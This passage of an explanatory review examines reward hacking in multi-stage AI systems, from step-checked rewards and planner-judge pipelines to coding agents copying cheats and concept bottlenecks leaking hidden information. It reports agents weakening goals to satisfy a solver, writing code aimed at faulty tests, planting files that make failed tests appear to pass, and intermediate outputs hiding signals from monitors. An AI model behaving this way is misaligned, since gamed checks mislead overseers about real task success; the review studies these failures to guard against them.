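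Later research supports much of DeepSeek's case. *PRMBench* (2025) tested process reward models on 6,216 examples with more than 83,000 labelled steps, and found them only partly able to detect faulty reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates checks against known answers as the most resistant to hacking, and process reward models as more likely to reward length. Tiwari and colleagues' results show that the danger remained in 2026. DeepSeek's word "inevitably" may still be too strong, since Cheng and colleagues prevented the immediate collapse by changing how training combined the scores.

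The first version of DeepSeek's model, which was rewarded only for its answers, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### Paying only when every step is right

If learned judges are the weak point, one solution is to check the steps exactly. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (December 2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested a reward that depends on such a check. Let O be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let V be the fraction of the required steps that the model got right. The strict reward is

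R = O if V = 1, and R = 0 otherwise.

They also tried mixtures of the form

R = αO + (1 − α)V,

where α sets the weight of the final answer. The table applies these rules to a problem with 12 required steps.

| Solution | Answer only | Mixture with α = 0.2 | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 12 steps right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, 6 steps right | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 11 steps right | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

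The researchers could check each step exactly because a program had generated the problems. It first built a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos, and then turned the graph into a word problem. The researchers therefore knew every quantity the solution needed, its value, and which other quantities it depended on. The model wrote its solution as a series of definitions, which a second program converted back into a graph. A step counted only if it defined the right quantity, derived it from the right earlier ones and got the right value. Padding a solution with extra steps earned no additional reward.

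The model, which had only 100 million parameters, first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations and then trained by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. The researchers tested it on problems with 15 to 20. Adding step checks to the reward raised its first-attempt success by 4–5% and reduced structural errors in its reasoning. Putting 80% of the reward's weight on steps gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. The strict reward also brought substantial gains.

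Zhang and colleagues conclude that checking steps reduces reward hacking, by which they mean reaching right answers through invalid reasoning. But their test counted a solution as correct only if it passed the same step check they used in training, and a model trained to pass a check should get better at passing it. The experiment also included no flawed checker for the model to exploit, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with one.

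Requiring an exact match with the graph would also fail a valid solution that took a different route. The strict reward gives no credit for a near miss, so the model can learn from it only if it can already solve some problems completely. The researchers had chosen training problems at about that level of difficulty.

Even with the strict reward, the final result reinforces every step that led to it, so the training is not local. With a weaker checker, this training could teach the model multi-step hacks, which step rewards alone did not prevent in the MONA experiments.

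### Separate modules with separate scores

All these methods score the work of a single model. Gao, Liang and colleagues, in *DeCoRL* (2026), instead gave the parts of a reasoning task to nine specialised modules, with jobs such as breaking down the problem, calculating, checking facts and verifying the logic. The modules work in parallel from the same input, and a fixed function combines their outputs. Module i receives the reward

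Rᵢ = αLᵢ + βCᵢ,

where α and β are weights. Lᵢ is a learned reward model's score for the module's own output. Cᵢ is the module's contribution, which is the score of the complete solution minus its score with that module's output removed. If a solution scores 0.9 with the fact checker's work and 0.7 without it, the fact checker's contribution is 0.2.

The tests suggest that this makes errors easier to diagnose. Gao and colleagues report that their system located errors correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a sequential model. When it attributed an error to a particular module, it was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 41.2%, though these two figures are not fully comparable because a sequential model has no separate modules. Average debugging time fell from 23.4 minutes to 7.3.

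A comparison between versions of DeCoRL avoids that problem. Removing the contribution reward cut the system's interpretability score from 84.0% to 51.9%. This complicates the argument for local training, because the reward that helped most with diagnosis is calculated from the complete solution.

The tests provide much less evidence about reward hacking. Each round of training first adjusts the modules one at a time, then trains them all together, end to end, to raise a single score for the complete solution. The same learned model supplies every score, so one flaw in that model can inflate a module's reward in two ways. For example, the module that checks style might learn to make a wrong answer sound authoritative, which could raise both its own score and its measured contribution.

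Gao and colleagues say that training in phases helps prevent reward hacking. Their evidence is that the system's score on one benchmark fell from 80.8 to 77.6 when they trained the modules only jointly, but that drop could have many causes. A direct test would track the reward during training alongside an independent measure of quality, as Tiwari and colleagues did, and check whether the reward rises without a matching rise in quality.

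### When step rewards help

Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and rewarding the process elsewhere. Unfortunately, exact checks on each step are easiest to build where the result is also easy to check. Zhang and colleagues could verify every step because they had the full solution before they gave the model the problem.

Other researchers are trying to score steps reliably without a known solution. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) uses Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, to label the steps of mathematical arguments. It then trains a model on those labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. The labels should be more reliable than labels from another model, but the trained model may still miss some kinds of errors.

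*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (August 2026) uses a program, rather than a learned judge, to check that each step has the declared kind of input and output. A step cannot pass this check through persuasive wording, but the check may cover only the form of the result. For example, a step that should return a list of relevant medical trials could pass by returning a list of irrelevant ones.

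| Source of the step scores | What a model could still exploit |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on human labels, as in the work of Lightman and colleagues | The judge's mistakes |
| The success of solutions continued from that step | Anything that makes an accepted answer more likely |
| A judge trained on a proof checker's labels, as in *LeanPRM* | The judge's mistakes on unfamiliar proofs |
| A program that checks each step, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Whatever the program does not check |
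| Comparison with a known solution, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues | Little, but only where the solution is known |

Step rewards should therefore reduce hacking when the steps can be checked and the checker remains reliable as the model is optimised against it. The clearest case so far is artificial arithmetic. Agents that browse the web or operate software are much further from meeting these conditions, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Developers then tend to estimate an action's value from its eventual results, which is a return to outcome supervision.

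## Dividing work among planners, judges and editors

Developers can also divide a system's work among different roles, so that one writes a plan, another judges it and a third repairs it. The judge might catch reward hacking in the plan, but this depends on what each role learns from and whether the roles tend to fail on the same cases.

### Solving an easier problem

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on planning problems, where the hack could be measured. A language model translates a request in ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language for planning. The translation lists the objects, the starting position, the goal, and each possible action with its conditions and effects. A conventional program called a solver then looks for a series of actions that reaches the goal. If it finds one within 60 seconds, the translation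 counts as a success.

The solver doesn't get the original request, so the model can succeed by writing an easier problem than the one it received. Suppose someone asks for block A on top of block B, and block B on top of block C. The model could leave out the second half of the goal, and the solver would find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

To measure this, the researchers compared the translations with reference versions that the model never saw in training. They called a translation faithful if it kept the original goal, objects and rules. Solver success is the share of all problems for which the solver found a plan, and faithful success is the share for which the translation was also faithful. Drift is the share of solver successes that were unfaithful:

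drift = (solver success − faithful success) / solver success.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The two untrained systems in the table use the same model.

| System | Solver success | Faithful success | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Untrained model that revises after solver errors | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
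| Training on solver success only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full system without its judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full system with actor, judge and editor | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on solver success alone raised the proxy by five percentage points compared with the untrained model's six attempts. Faithful success fell slightly, within the margin of error, but drift rose by much more than that margin. Weakened goals were the most common fault, accounting for 38% of the unfaithful successes. They affected about 5% of all problems, compared with less than 1% for the full system. Most of the full system's few unfaithful translations had other faults, especially mistakes in the rules for actions.

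### Why the judge helps

In the full system, the actor writes the translation and the judge predicts whether the solver will succeed. If the solver fails, the editor reads its error messages and makes up to five repairs. A single network plays all three roles. They share about 95% of its parameters, and each role has a small part of its own. The actor and editor receive the rewards

actor: b₀ + 0.3s

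editor: b_T − 0.1T

where b₀ is 1 if the solver succeeds with the first translation and 0 if it fails, s is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and b_T is the solver's verdict after T repairs. The judge learns to predict b₀.

The actor needs its own reward because a good editor can make up for bad drafts. If the editor could fix any draft in two repairs, a reward based only on the final version would be 0.8 whether the first draft was right or badly wrong, so it would not train the actor to write better first drafts. In the tests, the solver succeeded with 46.2% of first drafts, and repairs raised this to 70.8%.

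It is harder to explain why the judge reduces drift. The judge was trained without labels showing which translations were faithful, and it learned from the same solver verdicts that the actor could exploit. If it predicted those verdicts perfectly, s would equal b₀ and the actor's reward would be 1.3b₀. The judge would then add no information, and hacks would receive the same reward as honest successes.

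The real judge was less accurate than that, but its errors were useful because they favoured faithful successes. Its average score was 0.76 for faithful successes, 0.48 for unfaithful successes and 0.19 for failures. Given one faithful and one unfaithful success, it scored the faithful one higher 89% of the time. This may be because faithful translations resemble one another more than shortcuts do. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers similarly learned to recognise sound steps.

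At those average scores, the actor would receive a reward of 1.23 for a faithful success, 1.14 for an unfaithful one and 0.06 for a failure. The judge therefore gives the model a slight incentive to be honest when it can solve the real problem. But if it can't, it would still get about 20 times as much reward for writing an easier problem as for failing.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues prove that the judge's score differs from true correctness by at most ε + δ on average, where ε is how often the solver's verdict disagrees with true correctness and δ is the judge's largest error in predicting the solver. The bound is reassuring only if hacks are already rare, because every hack adds to ε. Improving the judge's predictions would reduce δ but could also erase the accidental distinction between faithful and unfaithful successes.

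### Shared or separate networks

The researchers also argue that sharing one network limits hacking. Training makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters, and some of these could raise the actor's reward without making its translations more correct. Write J for the actor's expected reward, C for expected correctness and a for a positive constant. The direction that most favours hacking is

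g = ∇J − a∇C,

where ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase. An adjustment Δ produces a hacking gain of about g · Δ. If Δ has a length of at most 1, the largest possible gain is the length of g. For a random g, this grows with the square root of the number of directions available:

separate networks: about σ√P

shared network: at most about σ√h

Here P is the number of parameters in the actor's own network, h is the number of parameters in the shared network that belong only to the actor, and σ is the typical size of each component of g. In the tested system, each role's private part was about 1.67% of the network. A separate actor with a whole network the same size as the shared one would have a potential gain about √(1/0.0167) ≈ 7.7 times as large.

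The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the hacking direction is equally likely to point anywhere and that training the judge and editor constrains every direction in the shared part of the network. If that training leaves k directions unconstrained, the bound for the shared network rises to about σ√(h + k). The theorem also covers only one small adjustment, while training consists of a long series of them.

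A more serious limitation is that, for the shared network, the theorem covers only adjustments that leave the judge and editor unaffected. All three roles learn from the solver's verdict, so an adjustment that made the whole network favour easier problems could raise the actor's and editor's rewards and make the judge's predictions more accurate. The theorem does not cover this kind of hack, which is the kind the researchers most wanted to prevent.

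They also trained three separate 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task with disguised names. The separate models solved 0% of the problems, while the shared system solved 71%. This result shows a failure to learn and does not measure hacking, although the researchers call it consistent with their theorem. A system that hacked would have high solver success and low faithful success. The separate models had no solver successes, so their drift would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

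An actor alone and an actor with an editor also scored 0% on this task. Elsewhere, the paper reports a faithful success rate of 13% on the same task for the system without its judge, and it does not explain the difference. A fair comparison would train shared and separate networks until they solved about the same number of problems, then measure the drift of each.

The usual argument for separate networks is that a judge should not share the planner's misunderstandings. But different models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula for n judges whose errors have correlation ρ shows how much this matters:

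n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The ten judges thus provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, no number of judges would provide as much information as five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of models did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

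These studies measured ordinary mistakes by models that were not being trained against each other. Optimisation could make the problem worse, because a planner trained to win a panel's approval gets the most reward by finding mistakes that the judges share.

### Choosing plans by their results

A judge could instead rate a plan by the results the next stage gets from it. In *PARM*, Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage system of this kind for optimisation problems such as scheduling and resource allocation. One model formulates the problem mathematically, and a second writes a program to solve it. A selector at each stage picks the most promising of 32 candidates.

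The selectors learn from the whole pipeline. If Fⱼ is a candidate formulation, its label during training is

R(Fⱼ) = 1 if at least one program written from Fⱼ passes the final check, and 0 otherwise.

Fan and colleagues chose this rule because a formulation can look good by itself and still be useless to the next stage. For example, it may be mathematically correct but too complicated for the second model to turn into working code. A selector that learned only from the quality of formulations would keep choosing formulations like this.

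This is the opposite of local training, and it introduces the outcome-based approval that MONA is designed to avoid. The rule can also give faulty plans good labels. Suppose a program written from a faulty plan has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer anyway. If the developers try ten programs, the plan has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of a good label. A formulation that omits a constraint can also earn a good label if the constraint doesn't affect the best solution.

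The researchers reduced the danger by training only the selectors and leaving the two writing models unchanged, so the writers could not learn to exploit a selector's mistakes. A selector could still pick a candidate that happened to benefit from its mistakes.

The gains were modest. Compared with a single attempt at each stage, the trained selectors raised the share of correct answers on three sets of problems, from 39% to 50%, from 9% to 13% and from 9% to 12%. On a fourth set, of only 19 problems, the share stayed at 11%. Selectors that had not learned from the pipeline scored 44%, 11%, 11% and 16% on the same four sets, so much of the improvement came from choosing among many candidates. On school mathematics, the trained selectors raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.3%.

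These figures measure accuracy, not reward hacking. On a set of industrial problems, the chosen programs ran without errors 53% of the time but were right only 13% of the time. A final check that accepted any program that ran would have approved many formulations of the wrong problem.

Longer pipelines would also make labels scarcer, because an early stage counts as successful only if every later stage can succeed. Even with two stages, each set of problems in the optimisation data produced at most 4,377 pairs of good and bad formulations, but at least 40,806 pairs of programs.

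### How many steps?

Sahoo and Junkin report that the number of steps affects how often a system hacks its reward. In their system, a planner sets goals at several levels of detail, a coordinator distributes them, and four executors carry them out. They found the most hacking with about 4 to 8 steps, and claim that 12 to 25 steps reduced it by 34% across four kinds of failure. If this were generally true, splitting a task into a handful of stages could lead to more reward hacking than any other choice.

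The evidence is far too weak to support such a rule. The parts were small networks in the style of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained them on 1,000 examples of people's preferences between chatbot answers and tested them on 50 more. Some categories of failure had few or no test examples. The published configuration lists divisions into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, and only one of these is in the recommended range.

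The labels are a further problem, because the researchers did not base them on seeing the system pursue a proxy at the expense of a known goal. They labelled a layer of the network as showing reward tampering, for instance, if its average activity and a detection score both exceeded thresholds they had chosen on validation data. Different thresholds could have produced a different pattern.

In the trained system, the correlation between proxy and true rewards was −0.28, so outputs with higher proxy rewards tended to have slightly lower true rewards. If this figure comes from all 50 test samples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.52 to just below zero. The correlation is weak evidence that the two rewards conflict, and it does not suggest that dividing the task aligned them.

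Sahoo and Junkin found the most hacking at a moderate number of steps. They suggest that too few steps constrain the system too little and too many add noise, but that would predict the least hacking at a moderate number. They acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation, that it might reflect the network's limited capacity, and that the best number of steps may depend on the task. They had not yet tested whether the planner, coordinator and executors contributed anything beyond the number of steps.

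### Agents that copy one another

Adding more agents gives the most protection when they fail independently. Vaid tested whether they do, using programming problems with one faulty test, so that no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

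If four agents cheated independently at that rate, all four would do so in about 1 task in 42,000. But suppose that one agent works first and the other three see its accepted work. At the 94% rate that Vaid found among agents shown an accepted cheat, the chance that all four cheat is

0.07 × 0.94³ ≈ 0.058,

or about 1 in 17.

Part of the reason seems to be that agents treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents in teams with no earlier work to copy cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Since most agents still copied the cheat, the record probably also led them to cheat by showing them a method that worked, which no honest teammate could do.

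The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though a third of the agents still cheated despite its rejections. The reviewer and those agents used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model can recognise a hack as a judge and still commit it as a worker.

The spread of cheating also depended on what passed from one task to the next. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Limiting what one stage hands to the next may therefore keep some hacks from spreading, although others could still spread through notes.

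Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

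Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking with earlier models. After seeing ten examples of a teammate's work on other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of hack in 85% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

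Their study also shows that a hack can pass from a planner to a coder in ordinary language. They gave small open models information about the testing software, then trained them on programming tasks with a checker the models could fool. The models learned tricks such as adding a file that made failed tests appear to pass. The researchers then used these models as planners for 13 other models that had not been trained this way.

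With one of the planners, all 13 coders produced some hacks. Llama-3.3-70B hacked on 16% of problems with a single attempt, and on 41% when the planner and coder could revise their work after seeing the checker's results. Claude Opus 5 never exceeded 3%. With a planner that had not learned to hack, no coder exceeded 1%. Using different models for planning and coding was therefore not enough to make the coder reject a bad plan.

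When Hu and colleagues asked coders to check their own work, every coder delivered fewer hacks, but most still delivered some. Separate verifiers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the original checker, which suggests that a verifier should judge the code without that information.

The researchers also gave the same task to four coders, one of them trained to hack, and had another model combine their work. If at least one of the other coders had also passed the checker, almost no hacks reached the final program. When only the hacking coder had passed, some of the combining models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often kept its hack.

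## What readable intermediate results reveal and what they miss

The planners that Hu and colleagues trained passed on their hacks in ordinary language, so people reading the plans might have caught some of the hacks. Researchers can more easily measure how much readers can catch in a concept bottleneck model, because its intermediate result is a list of named facts that they can compare with the truth.

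### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and named, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The concept stage f₁ looks at the X-ray x and scores ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The decision stage f₂ turns those scores into a grade y between 0 and 3:

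y = f₂(f₁(x)).

If a radiologist sees that the model has scored a flaw in the image as a bone spur, she can correct the score and the model will recalculate the grade. A second model identified 200 species of bird from 112 features such as wing colour.

Each training example comes with the true concepts and the true answer, and there are three ways to use them:

- In *independent training*, the concept stage learns to predict the true concepts, and the decision stage learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
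- In *sequential training*, the concept stage learns in the same way, but the decision stage learns from the predicted concepts, so it can adapt to their errors.
- In *joint training*, both stages learn together to reduce L(f₂(f₁(x))) + λL₁(f₁(x)), where L is the error of the answer, L₁ is the error of the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

In independent and sequential training, errors in the answer never change the concept stage, so that stage is trained locally. Joint training with λ = 0 is ordinary end-to-end training.

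| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named concepts reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training recovered most of the loss by letting the model adjust the concepts to suit the answer.

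When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with the true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, independent training gave the best results because its decision stage had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predictions with the true values slightly increased the error, because the decision stage had come to depend on scores that did not match the concepts they were labeled as.

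The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end model misidentified 63% of the birds, while the three concept models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a feature such as black wings, so that feature appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the concept stage was less likely to learn to associate it with one. The researchers don't expect this benefit from an arbitrary list of concepts.

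### What a decision tree exposed

Reinforcement learning agents can also decide from named concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents, which play Atari video games in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
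2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to calculate relations between objects, such as distance, and quantities such as speed.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these properties and relations.

The researchers first trained the action selector as a small neural network that learned from the game's rewards. They then converted it into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the tree once selected a right turn because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

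The researchers tested the agents on nine games, training each version three times with different random seeds. For the "guided" versions, they removed concepts they considered irrelevant and sometimes added rewards. On eight of the nine games, the guided agents roughly matched or beat ordinary agents, which choose moves directly from the picture. The exception was Boxing, where the unguided SCoBots did better than both. However, the ordinary agents were not at their best in this comparison. In Kangaroo they averaged 790 points, but about 13,300 in an older version of the game with different training settings.

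In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the unguided agent's tree chose moves by comparing its own paddle's height with its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so closely that their heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

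Ordinary agents had a similar weakness, but the usual way of inspecting them did not reveal it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a decision, marked the ball and both paddles. This looked consistent with sensible play because such maps show only where the important information is, not how the agent uses it. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play as before, both the ordinary agents and the unguided SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play.

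To fix the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents scored as well as before in normal Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The repair was easy because the stages were separate and the faulty rule depended on one object that the agent didn't need.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. The unguided SCoBots tended to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. They stopped only after the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. This reward counted movement up and in the right direction along each floor. The guided agents then completed the level.

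Only Kangaroo is a case of reward hacking. The game's points were a poor proxy for rescuing the joey, and the agents earned them in a way the designers would reject. In Pong, the designers wanted the agents to beat the opponent, and the score measured that. The agents did win, but with a shortcut that works only while the opponent follows the ball. The original reward was not wrong, though a better one might discourage such a shortcut.

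Delfosse and colleagues explain the punching by saying that it earns more than climbing. Their scores leave some doubt about this, because the guided agents averaged 4,050 points and the unguided ones 2,777. The unguided agents may have learned only to collect the points that were easiest to find.

The stages did not prevent the hack. The unguided agents had the same kinds of stages and an equally readable tree, but their action selector learned from the game's score, and the game gave points for punching. Kangaroo is weaker evidence than Pong that reading a tree helps, because anyone watching the agent play could see it ignoring the joey. In Pong, the agent's play looked normal until the researchers hid the opponent.

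Added rewards can fail too. In the skiing game, the player should pass between pairs of flags on the way down, but the game rewards this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distances from the next two flags. The concepts made this reward easy to write, but it was still a proxy, and the agent exploited it by stopping between the flags. After they added a reward for speed, the guided agents came close to human scores, while ordinary and unguided agents did worse than random play.

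All these results depended on a nearly perfect first stage. The object extractor read positions from the game's memory instead of recognising objects in the picture, so the later stages received reliable input. When the researchers hid 5% of objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels, the agents learned comparably well on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose their moves with neural networks, so the test provides little evidence of how well the readable trees would handle errors.

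### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept score that a neural network has learned may carry information beyond the concept it is named after. This is called leakage, and it can mislead someone who reads only the name. A distance calculated with a fixed formula doesn't have this problem, because it measures exactly what its name describes.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with pictures of handwritten digits. They chose two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so it couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. They trained the concept stage first, without reference to odd and even, and then trained a decision stage to tell odd from even using the concept stage's two scores. The decision stage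 was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores were useful because they were probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. For instance, a 9 might score slightly higher on "is a 4" than a 0 does, because it looks more like a 4. These small differences describe the digit's shape, and the decision stage learned to use them. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training partly because it mitigates leakage. Sequential training does remove the concept stage's incentive to encode extra information, but the digit example shows that useful information can still get through.

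Joint training rewards concept scores that carry extra information useful for the final answer. In another experiment, the answer depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a network that used the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, while the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of the jointly trained model's two concept scores also carried information about the third number and could predict it at about 0.75.

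Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of this information, but not necessarily all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of input, so a long list of answers can describe a picture in detail even if each item seems harmless.

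An intermediate result can also carry information that is invisible to people. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies a system in which one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards the system for maps that look real and for reconstructed photographs that match the originals. These aims conflict, because a real street map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof.

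The networks satisfied both by hiding the details in the map. In one example, a white roof patterned with black dots appeared on the map as solid grey, yet the second network reproduced the dots exactly. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked plain. Adding random noise of about 3 levels out of 256 to the map, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also ruined the reconstruction.

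The visible map would have misled anyone trying to learn what the second network used. Similarly, the summaries in the loan application experiment passed on the applicants' nationality without a monitor detecting it. In both cases, the check covered only what the intermediate result appeared to contain. The fragility of the hidden signal suggests that one could look for leakage by altering an intermediate result without changing its readable meaning and seeing whether the final output changes.

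### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy figures don't help much in finding leakage, because leakage often makes a model more accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young" because doing so raises the score of the correct answer, "male".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. They replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true ones, then measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a decision stage trained on true concepts.

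| Data | Concepts right | Answers right | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers, model A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Artificial table of numbers, model B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes, model A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes, model B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| Three-dimensional shapes, model A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Three-dimensional shapes, model B | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

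Both models of three-dimensional shapes seemed perfect, but an overseer who replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts would have ruined one model's performance, because its decision stage relied on extra information in those scores.

Parisini and colleagues also devised a direct measure. Write c for the true value of a concept, ĉ for the model's score and y for the correct answer. Let I(c, y) be the amount of information that c gives about y, and H(y) the total uncertainty about y. The leakage from the answer into that concept is

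I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y),

or zero if this is negative. If knowing whether a bird has black wings removes 20% of the uncertainty about its species, and the model's score for black wings removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A companion measure compares how much the concepts reveal about one another. Across eight sets of data, the first measure had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with the shortfall after substituting true concepts.

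The researchers found more leakage when training gave the concepts little weight, when the scores could take many values, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample may have concepts for how the tumour looks but none for whether the cancer has spread. Joint training then tends to make the model encode signs of spread in its other scores. A doctor who corrects the score for the tumour's grade may unknowingly delete that information.

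A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both measures for four kinds of concept model. One scored almost exactly zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the picture without using its concepts. The measures also examine concepts one at a time or in pairs, so they could miss information spread across a larger group.

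### Removing leakage or living with it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to what the usual training leaves out. It requires a concept's score to contain the concept, but nothing requires the score to contain only that. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire picture. They add a training penalty that pushes towards

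I(z, x | c) = 0,

where z is the model's internal value for the concept and x is the picture. This means that once someone knows the true concept, z gives no further information about the picture. In practice, a small network tries to predict z from c, and training penalises whatever it can't predict.

This makes the concepts more trustworthy, but if the list of concepts is incomplete, the decision stage loses information it needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so useful models need some leakage. The proposed solution keeps the extra information separate from the concepts, so that correcting a concept doesn't destroy that information. Training also includes cases where the model receives all the true concepts and must give the right answer, which teaches the decision stage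 to respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird pictures with only 22 concepts. A model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model without them identified 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the model with unnamed values also did better when the researcher supplied the true concepts. For each species, the researcher compared the five inputs that each decision stage weighted most. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random seeds shared.

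These results are good for correction but less reassuring for detecting a hack. Most of the improvement of about 26 percentage points must have come from information that the 22 concepts do not express. Someone who reads the concepts can understand and correct part of the decision, but can't tell what the rest depends on. If a background or some other loophole helps the model score well, the unnamed values are an obvious place for it to be encoded. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that learned shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem for neural networks generally and does not try to show that this design avoids them.

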